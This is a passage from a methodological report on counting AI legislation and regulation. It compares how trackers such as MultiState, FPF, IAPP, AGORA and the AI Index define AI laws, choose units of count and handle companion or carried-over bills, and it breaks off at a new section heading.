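# Measuring AI Regulation Across Jurisdictions: Definitions, Coding and Reliability

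## What counts of AI regulation measure and who produces them

Counts of AI regulation tally the bills, laws and other official documents in which governments address artificial intelligence. Several organisations publish such counts, and their totals for the same place and year can differ widely. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the public tracker of a US firm that follows legislation for its clients, counts 1,208 AI-related bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit group that works on data policy, counts 210. Both figures can be correct because MultiState includes almost any bill that touches AI, including bills on facial recognition and self-driving cars, while FPF includes only bills that could affect private companies that build or use AI.

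Commentators cite totals like these as evidence that governments over-regulate AI, keep pace with it or fall behind. Often they cite the number of bills. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an "explosion of regulation" in the states and gives the growing number of bills introduced as the first sign of it. But most bills never become law, so they never regulate anyone.

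### Bills, laws and weaker instruments

A bill is a proposed law. In the US Congress, a committee usually examines it before the full chamber debates, amends and votes on it. The other chamber then repeats the process. Once both have agreed, the president signs the bill into law or vetoes it, and a two-thirds vote of both chambers can override the veto (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, *Making Laws*). States follow much the same path, with a governor in the president's place. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. A count of introduced bills includes both, while a count of enacted laws includes only SB 53.

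Few bills become law. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a scan of the official status records of 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015. It found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14, or about 2.5%, had become law. State legislatures pass a larger share, but MultiState puts the average for state bills on all subjects below 15%.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Statutes often leave the detail to government agencies, which then write regulations that also bind the public. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, a primer from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, explains that Congress lets agencies write rules with "the force and effect of law". Agencies also issue guidance to explain how they read the law or intend to use their discretion. CRS's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021)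 notes that guidance lacks the force of law, but it also records the complaint that agencies use guidance to bind the public anyway, without proper accountability. A document's formal status may therefore understate its effect in practice.

Standards are technical or managerial specifications, which companies generally adopt by choice unless a law or contract requires them. A law can also refer to standards without setting their content. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. National strategies are the least binding, since a government can announce one without obliging any company to do anything. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's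 Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks which countries have published a strategy and tells readers to treat the results as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

"Instrument" is the umbrella term for all these documents. A count may include one kind or several, and the chart's label may not show which. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports 58 AI-related federal regulations in the United States in 2025. It uses "regulations" for both agency rules and executive orders, which are a president's instructions to the federal government, and 28 of the 58 came from the Executive Office of the President. One example in the report is the January 2025 order that told agencies to suspend or rescind actions they had taken under the previous administration's AI order, so a step towards deregulation adds one to the number of regulations. Similarly, a tally of enacted state AI laws gives Montana's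 Right to Compute Act the same weight as any other law, although the act mainly limits what the government may restrict and also requires risk management for critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

### Who counts, and for whom

Researchers and public bodies produce the international counts. The AI Index takes its figures on national laws from Digital Policy Alert, a database covering more than 50 jurisdictions and over a dozen policy areas, including AI. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss non-profit, has run the database since 2021, and its staff follow each measure from draft to removal. The AI Index uses only the laws that Group of Twenty (G20) countries have enacted, and its team adds its own count for the US states. Many readers see the G20 numbers in charts that republish them, such as Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since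 2016, as of 2025* (2026).

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a broader collection. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the Navigator, which succeeded the OECD's AI policy database, holds more than 1,300 "initiatives" from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. "Initiatives" include much more than laws. The OECD consulted national contact points when it built the tool. These officials submit information on their countries' policies, so the tool's contents depend partly on what governments choose to report.

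The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produces AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. The archive dates from 2024 and holds the texts of more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. Researchers can search it by theme. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, written by the CSET team behind the archive, acknowledges that AGORA leans heavily towards the United States. The team aims to cover all federal laws and regulations since 2020, and collects state and foreign documents as it comes across them.

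For the US states, a common reference is the list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that serves legislators and their staffs in the states, commonwealths and territories. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, a University of Denver project by the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, matches its own bills against NCSL's. It also relies on NCSL's status entries to identify which bills have advanced, because the bulk data it starts from doesn't record this in a standard way.

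The remaining trackers serve people with a practical stake in the bills. MultiState's clients want warning of anything that could affect them, and MultiState describes its definition of "AI-related" as an amalgamation of many clients' perspectives, so its tracker covers a wide range of bills. FPF covers a narrower range because its readers need to know what companies will have to do. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, is narrower still and follows only bills that bind private organisations across many sectors. In October 2025 its directory of enacted laws had seven entries, from four states.

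Three laws from 2025 show how a tracker's purpose affects which laws it includes. Mississippi's SB 2426 concerns a task force to study AI. MultiState includes it, but the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) excludes bills that establish task forces, and the IAPP excludes it because it puts no duty on private organisations. Illinois's HB 1806 restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy. MultiState and FPF include it, but the IAPP omits it because it concerns a single sector. California's SB 53 appears in all three. None of these choices is a mistake, since a compliance officer at a software company has little use for the Mississippi law, while a political scientist who studies legislative attention to AI would want it in the data. It is a mistake, however, to take a total from a tracker with one purpose and use it for another, for example by citing MultiState's 1,208 as the number of attempts to regulate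 AI companies.

### Reliability and validity

In this field, measurement means assigning documents to categories by a stated rule and then counting them. The people who assign them are called coders. Their written definitions, rules and examples form a codebook, and each category in it is called a code.

Suppose a team is counting the 2025 state laws that put duties on private businesses that use AI, and two coders disagree about Utah's SB 332. The law extends the state's AI Policy Act to July 2027. That act requires certain professionals, such as mental health providers, to disclose when a client is dealing with AI, and makes clear that fraud committed with the help of AI is still fraud. One coder leaves SB 332 out because it changes a date and creates no new duty, while the other counts it because the disclosure duty would otherwise have lapsed sooner. A similar inconsistency appears in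 MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which sorts the year's enacted laws by whether they put mandates on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems). It first uses the Utah act and its extension to illustrate laws without such mandates, and later lists SB 332 among the 26 laws that have them.

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which independent coders using the same codebook give the same codes to the same items. The team could improve it here by adding a rule to the codebook that a law that only changes a date creates no duty. FPF has a similar rule for counting enacted laws, and excludes those that only extend the effective date of an earlier law. With the added rule, ten coders would probably all give SB 332 the same code.

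Validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure, is separate from agreement between coders. With the new line, the team has a reasonable count of laws that created duties in 2025. If the team published that number as a measure of the duties that businesses in Utah face in 2026, it would not be valid, because a law that every coder marked "no" keeps the disclosure duty in force. Perfect agreement would not reveal this problem. Validity still requires some agreement, because if coders answer the question more or less at random, the total cannot be a valid measure of anything.

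Part of the difficulty is choosing the unit of count, or what counts as one item. The Utah act contains several provisions, or single rules, and only some of them put a duty on a business. A team that counts whole acts has to classify the whole act one way. Counting provisions lets a team record the disclosure duty and the fraud clause separately, but it takes more work and produces a much larger total.

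### From documents to a trend

Turning official documents into a count of AI regulation requires a series of decisions, and each one constrains the next. If the search misses a law, careful coding later cannot recover it. Political scientists have dealt with most of these decisions for decades, above all in the Comparative Agendas Project, which codes government activities by topic. AGORA's team is unusually open in its documentation about how it handles them, which makes it a good example.

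1. Which documents belong? The test is the inclusion rule. AGORA's team admits documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 stays out, even though it can apply to a discriminatory algorithm, and agency guidance that applies the Act to AI comes in. Somebody also has to find the candidates. AGORA's screeners go through official collections such as Congress.gov, partly by hand and partly with saved searches. For the G20 count the first step is an automated search of legislative websites for terms like "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks, as Our World in Data describes it.

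2. What is one item, and at what stage does it count? The annual US defence authorisation act is a huge law with a few AI provisions scattered through it. AGORA's team splits it, since an item there can be "an entire law or a thematically distinct, AI-focused portion" of a longer one, in the words of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*. The AI Index counts any such omnibus law once. In Digital Policy Alert the units are different again: Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*, distinguish "interventions" from "events" and follow each policy through its life cycle.

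3. Which categories apply? AGORA's annotators read each document in full and decide, for each of 77 codes, whether it applies anywhere in the text. The codes cover such things as the harms that a document addresses and the penalties or subsidies it provides.

4. Do the coders agree? A second annotator reviews every AGORA document and settles disagreements with the first, and the project's leaders decide the hard cases. This corrects errors. It does not measure how often two people working independently would have agreed, because the second one reviews work that the first has already done.

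5. How much of the work goes to machines? According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a language model drafts AGORA's summaries, and people assign the thematic codes. The team has considered using a model for draft codes as well.

6. How do the items add up over time? A series needs the same rules from year to year. Stanford HAI changed its method for national laws between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index, and warns that the numbers may differ from those it published before.

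7. What can one place's total say about another's? The AI Index credits the United States with 25 national AI laws from 2016 to 2025, the most in the G20, and South Korea with 17. The American figure leaves out the states, which by the report's separate count passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 alone.

8. What follows from the number? A claim that governance keeps pace with AI compares two things, and a tally of laws describes at most one of them. Even that one it describes only roughly, since, as Stanford HAI cautions, a single major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

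## Deciding which laws are about AI

The first decision in any count is which laws to include. Some teams search for a phrase and accept every result. Others have a person read each bill and judge whether it would change what companies must do. A search is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it selects laws by their wording rather than their subject. A reader can judge the subject, but reading takes time, and two readers may judge the same law differently.

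### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

A rule can wrongly include an instrument or omit an eligible one, meaning one that belongs in the count. Three measures describe how often this happens. Precision is the share of selected instruments that are eligible. Recall is the share of eligible instruments that the rule selects, and the false-positive rate is the share of ineligible instruments that it selects.

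In a hypothetical example, legislatures introduce 10,000 bills in a year, and 200 of them are about AI. One team searches the bills for the phrase "artificial intelligence", and another searches for a broad list of terms.

| Invented example | Phrase search | Broad library |
|---|---|---|
| Bills selected | 120 | 320 |
| Rightly selected | 108 | 190 |
| Wrongly selected | 12 | 130 |
| Missed | 92 | 10 |
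| Precision | 108 / 120 = 90% | 190 / 320 = 59% |
| Recall | 108 / 200 = 54% | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | 12 / 9,800 = 0.1% | 130 / 9,800 = 1.3% |

The phrase search selects fewer wrong bills, but its total is 40% too low, while the library's is 60% too high. A team that plans to read every selected bill should start with the library, because readers can discard its 130 wrong bills but cannot recover the 92 relevant ones that the phrase search misses. Neither raw total is good enough to publish, but a team that knows a search's precision and recall can correct its total by multiplying by precision and dividing by recall, which gives 200 for both searches.

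A low false-positive rate can be misleading when few bills are about AI. The rate here is only 1.3%, but 9,800 of the 10,000 bills are not about AI, so four in ten of the library's bills are wrongly included. Real collections are much larger. The University of Denver's tracker draws on more than 1.4 million bills, so a false-positive rate of just 0.1% would wrongly add about 1,400.

In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation cited more than 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler went through the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* and found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI. That gives a rough precision estimate of 60%, close to the invented library's, but it depends on what Adler counts as "about AI". MultiState, which deliberately includes self-driving cars and facial recognition, might count some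 of the bills he excluded. The check also doesn't measure recall, since it covered only bills already on the list.

### How laws define AI

Deciding which bills are about AI requires a definition of AI, and the laws do not share one. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook focused on the United States, traces almost all legal definitions of AI to four families.

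The oldest definition comes from the US defence authorisation act of 2018. Bills in Congress had mentioned AI since the 1970s, but this was the first bill to define it. Its five alternative descriptions include systems that learn from experience, systems that "think or act like a human" and techniques such as machine learning. Together they cover nearly any system that someone might call intelligent.

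The second family, which includes the EU's AI Act, follows the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) quotes the act as covering machine-based systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The third family defines "automated decision systems" by what people use them for. It began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill introduced in 2019 and revised in 2022 that has not passed. The 2022 definition covers any software or process that uses computation if the result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Critics often complain that this wording would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the bill, replies that spreadsheets are consequential technologies when people use them to make consequential decisions. Other terms limit the bill's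 scope, such as the size of the companies it covers and a list of "critical decisions" in areas like housing and employment.

The newest family covers general-purpose AI, meaning models with many possible uses. The EU's AI Act introduced it, and US laws on "foundation" or "frontier" models have related definitions. Legislators often add a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, to single out the largest developers.

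These differences affect selection in ways the drafters did not intend. The Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition includes "artificial intelligence techniques" as one example of what a decision system may use. A state bill that copies the definition will therefore appear in a search for "artificial intelligence", even if it mostly concerns simple scoring software. The California privacy agency's 2025 definition of automated decision-making technology lists no techniques, so a bill that copied only that definition would not appear, although both bills could cover the same hiring tool. The California rules also exempt spreadsheets and calculators, but only if they do not replace human decision-making, so whether the definition covers a program can depend on how a business uses it.

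A human coder who adopts a legal definition also adopts its ambiguities. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the EU act covers systems that infer how to decide their outputs and excludes those that do not. It remains unclear whether complex systems built from hand-written rules qualify. If a parliament regulated software that decides welfare claims by fixed rules, a coder using the EU definition could reasonably either count the law as being about AI or exclude it, while the law would clearly count under the "automated decision" family of definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank, observes that many policy definitions seem to describe only complex deep learning systems and so overlook harms from simpler ones. Its example is the algorithm that UK regulators used in 2020 to derive students' grades from teacher assessments and historical data.

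Definitions that compare machines with people cause a different problem. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that definitions based on a system's function cover more of the technology in use today than definitions based on human-like abilities, which mostly fit hypothetical future systems. A team that took the human-like wording literally could leave out laws on credit scoring or fraud detection. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) places South Korea and Kazakhstan in the human-like group and the EU and the United States in a group that emphasises autonomy, although the American definition of 2018 refers to both human-likeness and autonomy.

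Governments define even general-purpose AI differently, although the term is recent and they could have copied the EU's wording. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks the definitions in laws and policy documents into six elements, such as large scale, ability to perform a variety of tasks and use as a foundation for other systems. The EU's definitions contain all six. Japan's and South Korea's each contain four, but the only two they share are training on vast unlabelled data and being "advanced". A coder who required the ability to perform a variety of tasks would accept Japan's definitions and reject South Korea's.

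### Searching for one phrase

The AI Index uses the simplest rule to count state laws. Stanford HAI's team searches the websites of all 50 state legislatures and counts a bill only if its final enacted text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". Nobody has to decide what AI is, so anyone who repeats the search should get the same list. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the filter makes the data consistent but probably captures only part of what states do about AI.

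A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" misses laws that use other terms. A statute can ban "deepfakes" or "synthetic media" in election advertising, regulate "automated decision systems" in hiring, or license "autonomous vehicles" without using the phrase. The search also includes any law that contains the phrase, whatever the law is about. Examples are a state budget with one line that gives a university money for an artificial intelligence institute, and a law on semiconductor factories whose preamble mentions artificial intelligence as a reason to build them.

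The AI Index uses a different rule for its national figures, combining several search terms with manual checks. One of the American laws it highlights is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent and explicitly covers deepfakes. A similar state law that used the term "digital forgery" instead of "artificial intelligence" would not be included in the state count. The national and state figures therefore differ in their inclusion rules as well as in level of government.

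### Searching with a library of patterns

The University of Denver's tracker replaces the single phrase with about 128 search patterns, which software checks against bill titles and, when available, full texts. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data sorts the matches into two tiers. "Core" bills have AI as their primary subject, and their patterns include "neural network", "deepfake" and "automated decision system". "Adjacent" bills treat AI as a tool in another field, such as a healthcare bill on diagnostic software, and their patterns include "computer vision" and "natural language processing". These patterns would match many of the deepfake and automated-decision laws that a phrase search misses.

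To reduce false positives, the team checked the library against about 650 hand-coded bills and removed 36 patterns, including "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature". All four words have a meaning in AI (temperature controls how random a language model's output is), but legislators mostly use them for other things, such as the temperature at which a restaurant must store food. Removing such a word raises precision. It lowers recall only if some AI laws match no other pattern, as might happen with a short bill against "bias" in hiring software that contains no technical terms.

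A library of terms also needs to be updated as the language of bills changes. In the tracker's launch report, the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data describes "a vocabulary in transition", in which the use of "generative AI" and of terms for deepfakes and synthetic media is growing fast. A list of terms from 2019 would have missed bills that used only the newer words.

A list of patterns cannot distinguish a bill's subject from a passing mention. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, give the example of Arizona's HB 2889, a bill about pornography that mentions "facial recognition" once. To exclude such cases from their sample of 1,804 state and federal bills, they required a minimum number of keywords, either in total or relative to the bill's length.

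The threshold screens only bills that match solely on other keywords, such as "facial recognition" or "deep fake". Any bill that contains "artificial intelligence" is included without having to meet it, even if the bill mentions the phrase only in passing. Pham and colleagues criticise reports that count every bill with that phrase, but their own rule admits nearly all the same bills.

They did remove about 89 bills with budget-related words in the title, just under 5% of those that otherwise met the criteria, because budgets cover so many topics. MultiState, by contrast, includes budget items that encourage AI investment or education. Including budgets can wrongly count a bill as an AI law because of one line on AI training, while excluding them can miss rules that legislatures put into budget bills. For example, a filter on budget titles would remove New York's S 3008, which was part of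 the state's 2025 budget package. The Future of Privacy Forum lists that bill as the source of new safety duties for chatbots and of disclosure rules for prices that an algorithm sets from personal data.

### Judging whether a law addresses AI

Human screeners decide whether a law belongs in AGORA. They include a text only if it "directly and substantively" addresses AI, as Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. A text does not count as substantive if it mentions AI only in passing or in language without legal effect, such as the "findings" with which Congress often opens a bill or the commentary that agencies publish alongside a new regulation. Screeners would therefore exclude a semiconductor law that mentions AI only in its preamble.

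A law does not have to contain the words "artificial intelligence" to count. Screeners are to treat texts on machine learning, machine autonomy or algorithmic decision-making as generally in scope, and laws on autonomous vehicles and synthetic media can also qualify. This corrects the most obvious errors of a phrase search, both missing relevant laws and including irrelevant ones.

The remaining errors come from judgement. One screener might admit a law that sets minimum insurance for self-driving taxis because it governs the deployment of an AI system, while another might reject it because it is really about insurance. Arnold and colleagues try to limit such differences with written guidance, and encourage screeners to consult the team on hard cases. But a single person makes each screening decision, and AGORA's second annotator sees only the documents that person admits, so the second annotator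 can't catch a law that was wrongly rejected. The team hoped to introduce double screening if it had the capacity.

Reading is also slow, and the archive contains far less than its scope allows. A foreign law that would easily pass the test may be missing because nobody has looked at it yet. Such omissions lower recall just as a bad rule would, but fixing them requires more staff.

### Judging whether a law affects companies

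The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) and the IAPP select legislation by its effect on private organisations. FPF includes bills that could directly or indirectly affect how companies develop and use AI. It excludes bills that only mention AI, updates to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and state investment in workforce development, because it considers these less likely to put direct obligations on AI companies.

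Such exclusions remove many bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) breaks down NCSL's list of AI bills by category, and elections, housing and education account for about 19% of them. However, a bill's topic is an imperfect guide to its effect. A ban on software that recommends rents is a housing bill, but it would bind the companies that sell the software as well as landlords.

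The word "indirectly" means that the definition covers bills that put no duty on any company. Kentucky's SB 4, one of FPF's examples, sets rules for high-risk AI in government, which may affect firms that sell to the state. Arkansas's HB 1876 determines who owns content made with AI. FPF has good reason to cover both, but they would be false positives in a count of duties on AI companies.

The IAPP also requires bills to apply across sectors. Its *US state AI legislation* lists health care, price fixing, intimate deepfakes and employment as areas outside the cross-sectoral bills it tracks. For 2026, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* says that the tracker does not capture all of the year's trends, which include bills on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing, because many are specific to a sector. This requirement can separate laws that have the same practical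 effect. Colorado's AI Act is in the IAPP's directory because it covers hiring along with housing, medical care and other decisions, but a law that put identical duties on employers alone would be excluded.

Deciding whether a law is broad or narrow also takes judgement. The IAPP refers readers to its guidance for privacy laws, which treats a law as narrow if in practice it applies to only a handful of companies. California's SB 53 looks narrow by that guidance, because its main duties fall on the small number of largest frontier model developers, but the directory includes it.

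A rule based on legal effect has to specify whose obligations it is about, but people outside the trackers often treat the word "substantive" as a sufficient test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes most of 2025's state AI bills as harmless, citing study committees and liability for people who distribute AI-generated child pornography as examples. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) likewise argues that most AI bills are not substantive or apply only to specific sectors. These are fair points about the burden on AI developers, but although a study committee imposes no obligations, liability for distributing images binds everyone in the state.

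The table applies the five trackers' published rules to some typical cases.

| Type of law | AI Index (states) | Denver | AGORA | FPF | IAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban on intimate deepfakes, without the phrase "artificial intelligence" | Out | In | In | Out | Out |
| Hiring law on "automated decision systems", without the phrase | Out | In | In | In | Out |
| Self-driving car law, without the phrase | Out | Only if another pattern matches | In if substantive | Unclear | Out |
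| State budget with one line on artificial intelligence | In | In | Only the AI part, if substantive | Usually out | Out |
| Law that mentions artificial intelligence only in its findings | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

### General laws that never mention AI

All five trackers leave out the Civil Rights Act. Arnold and colleagues give two reasons for AGORA's choice. Older law that bears on AI has no clear limit, since it includes securities regulation, civil rights law and even judge-made rules on negligence. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a particular law applies, and if screeners had to settle such questions, the total would depend on their legal theories.

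The exclusion is practical, but it means the total leaves out some of the law that governs AI. AGORA's team set out to collect instruments that governments wrote in response to modern machine learning. The exclusion also has an odd result, because agency guidance on the Civil Rights Act and hiring algorithms counts toward the total, but a court decision that simply applies the act to such an algorithm does not.

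New laws can go uncounted in the same way. In the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia advises legislators that they sometimes should not define AI, or even mention it. Garcia argues that a law against a harm itself, such as discrimination, unsafe products or deception, will last longer than one that depends on a disputed technical term. A legislature that followed this advice would have regulated AI on purpose, but a tracker that looks for laws about AI would probably miss the law.

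AGORA's exclusions also affect studies that reuse its data. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on an earlier project that scored how extensively AGORA's documents cover 14 economic sectors. A document scores well on a sector only if it refers clearly and specifically to that sector, with several sentences of description. The paper notes that AGORA typically excludes generally applicable laws. Securities rules that apply to a bank whatever software it uses therefore cannot raise the score for finance. A low score may mean that finance lacks rules that apply to AI, or that its rules apply to AI without mentioning it.

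### Checking a rule against known cases

To calculate precision and recall, a team needs to know which items are truly about AI, and reasonable methods can disagree widely on this. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared three ways of finding AI research published since 2010: a search with more than a hundred terms and patterns, a method that combined keywords with machine learning, and a language model trained on the subject labels authors gave their own papers. Of the articles that at least one method selected, only 19% appeared on all three lists. Among the most-cited 1% of articles, the overlap was 32%.

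The choice of method can change the main finding. By CSET's method, China overtook the United States in highly cited AI research in 2018, while an analysis by the Allen Institute for AI had projected that this would happen in 2025. Murdick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different definitions of AI research and partly to other decisions, such as how to assign articles to countries. The figures concern articles and do not apply to laws, but a phrase search and a pattern library for bills differ in much the same way as the methods Murdick and colleagues compared.

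Authors label their papers by field, which gives a model thousands of examples to learn from, but Pham and colleagues found that legislatures label bills erratically. Maryland's HB 1331 carries tags that range from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Time", while Vermont's H 341 has no topic tags. Someone therefore has to code a sample of bills by hand.

How the team draws the sample determines which error it can measure. To estimate precision, it can read a random sample of the bills that the rule selected. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed bills are scattered among thousands that have nothing to do with AI. In the invented example, a random sample of 650 of the 10,000 bills would contain about 13 that are truly about AI. Estimated recall would be 92% if the rule missed one of them and 85% if it missed two. A better plan is to read extra bills where omissions are likely, such as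 those that say "algorithm" or "automated" but match no pattern, and to weight the results so that these bills don't count for too much.

Murdick and colleagues also recommend that any plain-language definition come with examples of what is and is not AI-relevant. AGORA, for example, excludes the Civil Rights Act but includes guidance that applies the Act to AI. A new screener learns more from this pair of examples than from the word "directly".

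An easier check is to compare lists. The Denver team matches its bills against about 2,600 that NCSL has tracked since 2019. A bill that is on NCSL's list but matches none of the patterns may be an omission, and someone can read it to find out. But NCSL's list also depends on an inclusion rule, so the comparison won't find laws that regulate AI without naming it if both lists leave them out.

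## Deciding what counts as one law and at which stage

After a team has identified the texts about AI, it has to decide how many items each text counts as. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 has 37 sections on AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, so it adds 1 to a count of laws and 37 to a count of sections. The team also has to decide whether to count an item when a lawmaker introduces it, when it becomes law or when people have to obey it.

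### Whole acts, sections and provisions

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Index's national figures count whole acts, and Digital Policy Alert's software removes duplicates using each law's number and formal title. AGORA's team splits large mixed laws, which it calls "packages", into smaller parts, usually sections or subsections.

Suppose a legislature passes four laws in one session. One is a defence act with 12 sections on AI, and the other three deal only with AI and have 10 sections each. The AI Index's rule gives 4 laws. AGORA's rule gives 15 instruments, because it splits the defence act, which is a package, into its 12 AI sections and counts each of the other acts once. Counting every section on AI gives 42.

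| Invented example | Defence act | Three AI acts | Total | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole acts | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Packages split | 12 | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| Every AI section | 12 | 30 | 42 | 29% |

The unit of counting affects both how active the legislature appears and which subjects it appears to prioritise. Defence dominates only under the middle rule, which splits the defence act but counts an act on AI as one law, however long it is.

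The same effect appears in real data. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 instruments from federal laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Defence authorisation acts contain 111 of them, and 19 other laws contain the remaining 36. Congress enacted five defence acts in that period, so the 147 instruments come from 24 laws. Defence acts account for 76% of the instruments but 21% of the laws. The Observatory concludes that Congress, "contrary to conventional wisdom", has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions, often for military and public safety purposes. If each act were counted as one law, the total would look much smaller and the military emphasis much weaker.

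A single section can contain several provisions. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act requires the Secretary of Defense to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems. It also bars contractors from using such AI on defence contracts and lets the Secretary grant waivers. The section would be one item in a count of sections but at least three in a count of provisions. Some projects code individual provisions, including the study of general-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions.

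Coding whole bills can hide what each rule applies to. The IAPP notes that bills increasingly set separate rules for several AI technologies, but its tracker does not show which rule applies to which technology. A bill that required disclosure that a chatbot is AI and required employers to audit their hiring software would look the same in the tracker as one that imposed both duties on both technologies.

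Smaller units also leave more room for disagreement. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies "nearly two dozen" AI-related provisions in the 2026 defence act, while AGORA's team found 37 sections. A section can hold several provisions, so the lower number probably reflects a narrower view of what relates to AI. A strict reader might, for example, leave out the section in AGORA's count that sets up a working group on the small-drone manufacturing industry.

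Even a single organisation may publish counts in different units. Digital Policy Alert supplies whole laws to the AI Index but ranks countries on its own website by the number of "policy changes" they propose or implement, so a country's two totals are not comparable.

### Companion, carried-over and reintroduced bills

A count of bills can include the same proposal more than once. Lawmakers often introduce the same text in both chambers, and the *Legislative Glossary* of Congress calls such pairs companion measures if they are "identical or substantially similar". New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 measure on frontier models, was A 6453 in the Assembly and S 6953 in the Senate. Because both chambers have to agree on one text, a pair normally yields one law at most. If 100 bills include 20 pairs, they contain 80 proposals. If 8 of those proposals become law, the success rate is 8% when counting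 bills and 10% when counting proposals.

Some legislatures identify companion bills themselves. The Texas Legislative Council's *Companions Screen* lists a bill's companions and how closely each is associated with it. Elsewhere, a team has to compare texts and choose a similarity threshold. Plural, a commercial bill tracker, treats two bills as related if they share at least 65% of their substantive sentences, according to its documentation page *What are related bills*. A team should not merge two bills based on similar wording alone, because two states can enact the same model bill as two separate laws.

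Bills pursued over two years can also be counted twice. Most state legislatures work in two-year sessions, and 44 states began the second year of one in 2026. By MultiState's count, 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over from 2025, while in the other 21 those bills died and lawmakers had to introduce them again. A sponsor who pursues the same bill in both years therefore introduces it once in a carry-over state and twice elsewhere. A tracker that counts every bill under consideration in a year, rather than only new ones, will also count a carried-over bill in both years.

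In Congress, unfinished bills lapse every two years. In August 2026, Congress.gov began linking these bills to their successors, according to the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov Enhancements for August of 2026* (2026). The "reintroduction" label requires the same official title and sponsor, and nearly identical text, in consecutive Congresses. A bill that a colleague takes over after its sponsor retires would not qualify, so a tally that relied on the label would still count some bills more than once.

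The website also gained a "contained in public law" label for bills whose text became law inside another bill. H.R. 8878, for example, became law as part of H.R. 6644. The scan that found 14 enacted laws among 558 federal AI bills used each bill's own status, so it would have missed any whose text Congress had moved into a defence act. The share of AI proposals that became law may therefore be higher than 2.5%.

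Resolutions need their own rule, because a team that discards everything with "resolution" in its name may lose some laws. A simple resolution concerns one chamber of Congress and often expresses its opinion. It lacks the force of law, according to GovInfo, the federal government's document service. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* explains that joint resolutions become law in the same way as bills, except for those that propose constitutional amendments.

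Published totals do not always make clear which kinds of measures they count. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* reports that 38 states "adopted or enacted" about 100 AI measures in 2025. Legislatures usually adopt resolutions and enact laws, so the figure may include both.

### From introduction to repeal

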